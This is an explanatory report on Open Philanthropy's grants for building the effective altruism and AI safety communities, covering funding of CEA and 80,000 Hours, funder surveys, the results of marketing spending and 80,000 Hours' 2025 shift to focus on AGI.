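The examples in the annual reviews moved towards AI. For 2022, Berger listed BlueDot's courses, the translation of effective altruism writing and a new journal, *Asterisk*. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) highlighted BlueDot again, along with a taskforce of software engineers who design tests of AI systems for the UK AI Security Institute. The team also issued two calls for proposals in 2024, one for building capacity to address transformative AI and one for programs and events on catastrophic risks in general. A chief executive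 chooses such examples partly for their appeal, so they suggest that AI received more weight but don't show how much more.

Zabel handed over to Eli Rose in early 2024. According to Berger in *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team*, Zabel had spent a year looking for a chance to step back, and the team had grown enough to make that possible. It had four members in March 2022 and eight on its 2025 staff list. Zabel now leads a team that looks for projects likely to be especially useful if transformative AI comes soon, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*.

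### The objection that the money steers effective altruism

CEA and similar organisations serve a movement that also cares about global poverty and animal welfare. Critics within the movement object that funding from a group concerned with catastrophic risks gives these organisations a reason to favour that group's causes. By the critics' count, the capacity-building team supplied 80 per cent of CEA's budget in 2023. The sister program for global health and wellbeing had a budget of only $10 million in its first year. One critic compared CEA to a medical studies centre funded mostly by a group interested only in cardiology, arguing that such a centre may do excellent work but should not present itself as speaking for all of medicine.

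The 80 per cent figure comes from the critics, but the record of at least one large grant supports their broader point. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2023) describes the $11 million grant of June 2023 as part of building a community focused on "global catastrophic risk reduction". Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) describes a grant made a month earlier as a way to grow the effective altruism community, and does not mention catastrophic risk. Good Ventures may have written either description some time after the award, so the difference does not show when the name changed. The June grant's description does show that CEA, a general body, received money for a narrower purpose.

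CEA received its grant as general support, but a funder can still influence a recipient this way because the recipient hopes for another grant. calebp described something similar at EA Funds. Without being told to, some fund managers there wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either calebp or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary.

One reply is that the sister program may have had a small budget because it judged community building a poor way to help the global poor or animals, and Open Philanthropy is free to spend its money where it expects the best results. The critics answered that CEA's incentives are the same either way. They also suspected that this judgment could be self-fulfilling. If general effective altruism organisations turn towards catastrophic risks because the money is there, people who care more about poverty may leave, which gives a funder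 of global health work even less reason to support those organisations. The critics wanted someone to fund conferences and introductory websites that favour no cause, regardless of how much each cause benefits. Whether that would be a good use of money depends on how much a broad movement is worth in itself, which neither side tried to measure.

After Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees. It called heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks, and said these fields needed more donors.

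EA Funds had already tested how easily it could raise money from other donors. By 21 December 2023, donations to its Long-Term Future Fund had used up all $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy had offered in matching money. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community itself, had drawn only $1.3 million in matching money. At least among these donors, it was harder to raise money for the general upkeep of the movement, even with Open Philanthropy tripling each gift.

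### One team, two funds

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it turned its focus areas into funds that outside donors can support separately. It explained that it wanted to work with more donors and that people kept confusing its old name with those of other organizations. Some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees mistook it for the Open Society Foundations.

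Coefficient Giving divided the capacity-building program's work between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which supports effective altruism work focused on catastrophic risks and projects that address several risks. It said that the team's members, structure and work had not changed, since the program had always combined AI projects with broader ones. It also said that its relationship with effective altruism was the same as before and that it would keep funding organisations like CEA.

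The split could matter more as outside money grows. A donor who worries about AI can now support one fund without also supporting the other, which pays for effective altruism groups. Coefficient Giving accepts that donors' choices may produce a different balance from the one it would choose. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving, so effective altruism groups did not face an immediate loss. The program entered 2026 as a single team with two funds.

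## The grants to 80,000 Hours in 2023 and 2024

Open Philanthropy awarded 80,000 Hours $15,917,238 in 2023, more than the $14,138,087 it had awarded in all previous years combined. It awarded another $6.6 million in 2024, its largest single award to the group.

| Award date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | General support | $1,200,000 |
| April 2023 | Marketing | $2,492,000 |
| May 2023 | General support | $5,575,238 (£4,408,000) |
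| October 2023 | General support (two grants) | $4,250,000 |
| October 2023 | Marketing | $2,400,000 |
| **Total for 2023** | | **$15,917,238** |
| October 2024 | General support | $6,600,000 |
| **Total for both years** | | **$22,517,238** |

The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's grants list. Grants can be spent in years after they are awarded, so the lower figure for 2024 doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was reducing its support. In a review published in September 2025, 80,000 Hours put its costs at about $9.1 million in 2023 and $10.4 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy's awards equalled 175 per cent of costs in 2023 and 64 per cent in 2024. Over the two years, they exceeded costs by about $3 million, even without counting other donors, so some of the money was presumably for reserves or for work in 2025.

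The entries don't name the charity that received the money. 80,000 Hours belonged to Effective Ventures until the end of March 2025, so the recipient must have been EV UK or EV US each time. Open Philanthropy set the May 2023 grant in pounds, which suggests EV UK but doesn't prove it. The other entries don't indicate which charity it was. 80,000 Hours had money at both charities, as its swap with the Centre for Effective Altruism shows. Each charity may have received one of the two general-support grants of October 2023, but this is a guess.

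The grant entries reflect the program's change of name inconsistently. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy placed its grant under "growing and empowering the community" of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. In October it used the new name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, for the general support grant but kept the older phrase for the marketing grant. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (October 2023)* (2023) also uses the older phrase, which already referred to catastrophic risk and left out effective altruism. Open Philanthropy described the recipient of general support in identical words before and after the change, as offering online content and one-on-one coaching to help people have more impact with their careers. Nothing in the entries suggests that the new name changed what the money was for.

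The entries are much shorter than those from 2017 and 2018. Open Philanthropy described the $6.6 million grant of October 2024 in three sentences, covering the amount, the recipient's work and the previous grant. Its entries from May 2023 onwards don't mention AI, conditions or the reasons for the amounts. Open Philanthropy may well have recorded these details internally. General support also lets 80,000 Hours spend the money on AI work, whether or not the funder mentions it.

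### One donor for most of the budget

In December 2023, 80,000 Hours asked the public for $1.2 million to fund the last fifth of its general budget for October 2023 to June 2024. Open Philanthropy had already funded the rest. The period was only nine months because 80,000 Hours was looking for a permanent chief executive and wanted to leave longer-term plans to that person.

If $1.2 million was a fifth of the budget, Open Philanthropy's share was about $4.8 million. That is somewhat more than the two general-support grants of October 2023, so part of an earlier grant may have made up the difference. The 80 per cent figure excludes marketing, which Open Philanthropy funded separately. If the October marketing grant covered the same nine months, Open Philanthropy provided about 86 per cent of the two budgets combined.

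Open Philanthropy is also the largest donor over the whole life of 80,000 Hours. By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million from all donors, according to its own figures. Open Philanthropy's 13 listed grants, from 2017 to early 2025, total $39.4 million, or about £31 million at $1.27 to the pound, which is nearly 70 per cent of that amount. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million.

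One forum commenter asked why anyone else should give to 80,000 Hours if Open Philanthropy would prop it up anyway. The commenter noted that both organisations had become much more longtermist, and thought there was room for a new careers service for people with other priorities. 80,000 Hours replied that it became interested in longtermism several years before its first grant from Open Philanthropy. It accepted that people who did not share its priorities had less reason to donate, and said it welcomed competitors. Someone involved in founding Probably Good, one of those competitors, confirmed that 80,000 Hours had given them a lot of encouragement and help.

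The reply answers the suspicion that Open Philanthropy bought the group's priorities, since 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 and the first grant came in March 2017. It is less convincing about the group's dependence on Open Philanthropy. A group that gets four fifths of its general budget from one funder would find it hard to change its mind about something that funder cares about, even if the two agreed from the start. 80,000 Hours said it valued having diverse funders, but for these nine months it sought only a fifth of its general budget from other funders.

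### What the funder's surveys can show

Open Philanthropy had some evidence that 80,000 Hours influenced the kind of people it wanted to reach. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people interested in longtermist work and asked what had most increased the good they could expect to do. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* listed 80,000 Hours among seven organisations, sets of groups and authors that seemed most influential across several measures.

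The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and Claire Zabel then selected whom to invite. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Each respondent could take $200 or direct it to a charity, and the survey probably took about three hours.

Open Philanthropy and its advisers also gave every respondent a weight, their best guess at how much good that person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with a weight of 100. Respondents rated 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points, such as −1 for a slight hindrance and 3 for help. An organisation *j* then received this share of the total:

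share of *j* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢₖ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of respondent *i*, *r*ᵢⱼ is the number of points that person gave to *j*, and *k* runs over everything that respondents rated. The best performers got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10 per cent of the total.

The weights could change the results considerably. OpenAI did much better with them than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit OpenAI. Anyone who thinks that working at OpenAI does harm would have to count those answers against it. Open Philanthropy kept the individual weights private, so outsiders can't redo the analysis with their own.

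The survey's strengths were that nearly nine in ten of those invited replied, and that they answered open questions about their lives before seeing any list of organisations. 80,000 Hours reported that, in the weighted results, it tied for the most mentions in those open answers. It came fourth when respondents picked their top four influences, and second when they rated a list.

But Rose warned that the answers were mainly success stories. The survey largely missed people who had drifted away from this work or never started it, and people whom the funder and its advisers did not know. Some of those advisers worked at organisations on the list, and leaders of 80,000 Hours and other organisations in the survey had advised on its design. Because the funder could see who had written each answer, it suggested that readers mostly ignore its own ranking. The same worry applies, more weakly, to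 the groups it funded, since respondents hoping for a grant had some reason to praise them.

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023. A member of its capacity-building team later published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Without prompting, 20 per cent of the 329 respondents named 80,000 Hours among the four biggest influences on their careers. Only university groups were named more often, at 25 per cent. The team again found respondents partly through organisations that do capacity-building work, and acknowledged that people may have thought of Open Philanthropy's grantees because they knew it was running the survey.

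A funder can use this kind of survey to learn who gets credit from the people it already values, which helps it decide where to find more of them. The survey can't show what those people would have done otherwise, or whether the funder is right to value them. Rose thought that most of the effects in the first survey dated from 2015 to 2018, and the second mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, so neither measures what 80,000 Hours did with the 2023 and 2024 grants.

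The separate EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the movement, suggests a similar reach. In 2024, 59 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, about the same as in 2022. A critic on the forum objected that influence is not the same as impact, because 80,000 Hours may draw people away from work that does more good by other people's standards. Someone on the survey's side replied that many of the things it measures, such as helping people stay involved, are valuable whatever cause one favours. That is a fair point about introductions to the movement, but a weaker defence of advice that favours one cause.

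### Career changes and the cost of growth

80,000 Hours also keeps its own count of career plan changes. By the end of 2022 it had tracked 604 cases in which people made a major decision, such as taking a job or switching causes, that they said they might not have made without 80,000 Hours. It expects to hear of only a fraction of such cases, so it estimated the true number at closer to 2,000, about 70 per cent of them unrecorded.

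The value of each change matters even more than the number of changes. 80,000 Hours estimated that an average change was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the world over a lifetime. At $200,000 each, about 113 changes would match the $22.5 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2023 and 2024, but at $20,000 each it would take more than 1,100. 80,000 Hours declined to give a figure for how its cost-effectiveness compared with the usual standard for funding, because much of its data contained personal details or came from analyses it could not share.

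In December 2023 a forum commenter questioned why 80,000 Hours had increased its staff by about 35 per cent that year when only clicks on job vacancies had changed much among its main measures of output. 80,000 Hours replied that some of the new staff worked on internal systems and that a manager had left the advising team. It agreed that returns were diminishing in several areas but still expected a bigger team to achieve significantly more. Its fundraising notice had also estimated that people took one to four years to change their plans after using its services, so the effects of a larger team would take time to appear.

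The fuller figures that 80,000 Hours published in 2025 make the comparison easier.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 | +53% |
| Costs | $6.66 million | $9.09 million | $10.38 million | +56% |
| Hours spent on the website | 119,649 | 153,164 | 157,239 | +31% |
| Hours of podcast listening | 275,194 | 306,205 | 374,880 | +36% |
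| Applications for advice | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 | +67% |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 | −7% |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 | +123% |
| Newsletter subscribers | 279,037 | 428,532 | 562,535 | +102% |

On these numbers, the commenter was too harsh about the website, where use grew by 28 per cent in 2023, though 80,000 Hours has changed how it tracks some of this. The complaint is better supported for the podcast, which grew by 11 per cent that year, and for advising, which grew by 6 per cent. The job board had the fastest growth in the table even though 80,000 Hours cut the staff time it spent on it in 2023, so the larger payroll is unlikely to explain that growth.

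These measures don't count career changes, and a few good calls could be worth more than many clicks. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board in 2024, some of which were volunteer projects or grants rather than jobs. It had also restarted a service that suggests candidates to employers. From 2023 to mid-2025, the service ran 491 searches and led to 24 known placements in which the search seems to have made some difference, about one for every 20 searches.

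#### The return on advertising

The marketing grants have the clearest results, which are mixed. From the start of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. Its newsletter subscribers doubled between 2022 and 2024, and it judged that on average the campaigns met or exceeded its expectations. In the second quarter of 2025, it analysed whom the advertisements were attracting and found that they were not bringing in especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut planned marketing spending from about $3 million a year to $1 million and moved towards producing its own videos and other material.

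Applications for advising rose by two thirds in two years, but the number of calls fell, so calls went from about a quarter of applications to a seventh. A larger pool lets advisers be more selective, and users' average rating of the calls rose slightly, from 5.88 to 6.03 out of 7. But 80,000 Hours named staffing as the main limit on advising, which more advertising doesn't address.

#### Whether more recruits could do harm

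Some critics doubt that recruiting people into AI safety is good, because some recruits end up making AI more powerful. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was loosely a result of such efforts. If so, the commenter thought, the efforts had probably done more harm than good.

Another commenter responded with a hypothetical example. Suppose 10,000 researchers work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe. A program that adds 500 to each side increases the first group by 5 per cent and the second by 50 per cent, and the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. This is reassuring if safety depends on the balance between the two groups, but the extra 500 capabilities researchers still do damage if safety depends on having enough time before powerful systems arrive. The post's author replied that critics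 who blame recruitment for the AI companies should also credit it for the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risks, without which the world would be less aware of those risks. The surveys can't be used to settle this disagreement, because Open Philanthropy counted employees of AI companies among the people whose careers it valued.

### The 2025 marketing grant and the turn to AI

Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.7 million for marketing in February 2025, a few months before 80,000 Hours concluded that its advertising was less cost-effective than it had hoped. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025) gives the grant's purpose as expanding the reach of the website, newsletter and advice service. It describes the grant as following support from December 2023, although the funder's earlier marketing award dates from October. At the new spending rate of $1 million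 a year, the grant would last well over two years. 80,000 Hours did not say in its review how much of the grant was left or whether it would use the money for something else.

On 20 March 2025, 80000_Hours and Bowerman announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that the group would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They thought companies might plausibly build it by 2030. The version on the group's website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), now refers to the next decade instead, because 80,000 Hours has come to think 2030 to 2035 is more likely than any earlier date.

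80,000 Hours argued that people had a limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms settled, and that it lacked the staff to cover AI safety well while also writing about everything else. It would keep its old articles online and continue to list other jobs, but with stricter standards. It would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI, and it accepted that this would leave those areas more neglected. It suggested that someone else might set up a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

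The forum post *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* called the decision potentially justified but objected that it lacked transparency and that the community had no chance to comment. Its author, a self-described newcomer, worried about losing a broad introduction to doing good. 80,000 Hours had called the change a bet that might not pay off, and said its values had not changed. It was not obliged to give the community a vote, but many people had come to rely on it as a general guide, and new organisations can't quickly replace that.

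Early audience figures were strong. A video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views by the time of the September review. By then, people had spent more than twice as many hours on the group's content in 2025 as in all of 2024. 80,000 Hours cautioned that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its other audiences, and that its review was more positive than a longer one would have been.

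The turn to AI brought 80,000 Hours closer in focus to the capacity-building team, which by then was also focused mostly on AI and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Neither organisation has said that the funder asked for the change. The Good Ventures entry for the February grant does not mention AI, and 80,000 Hours announced the change a month after the grant. 80,000 Hours said in September 2025 that it was not fundraising. Its donor list, updated in January 2026, also names Coefficient Giving as a donor in 2026 but gives no amount for that year.
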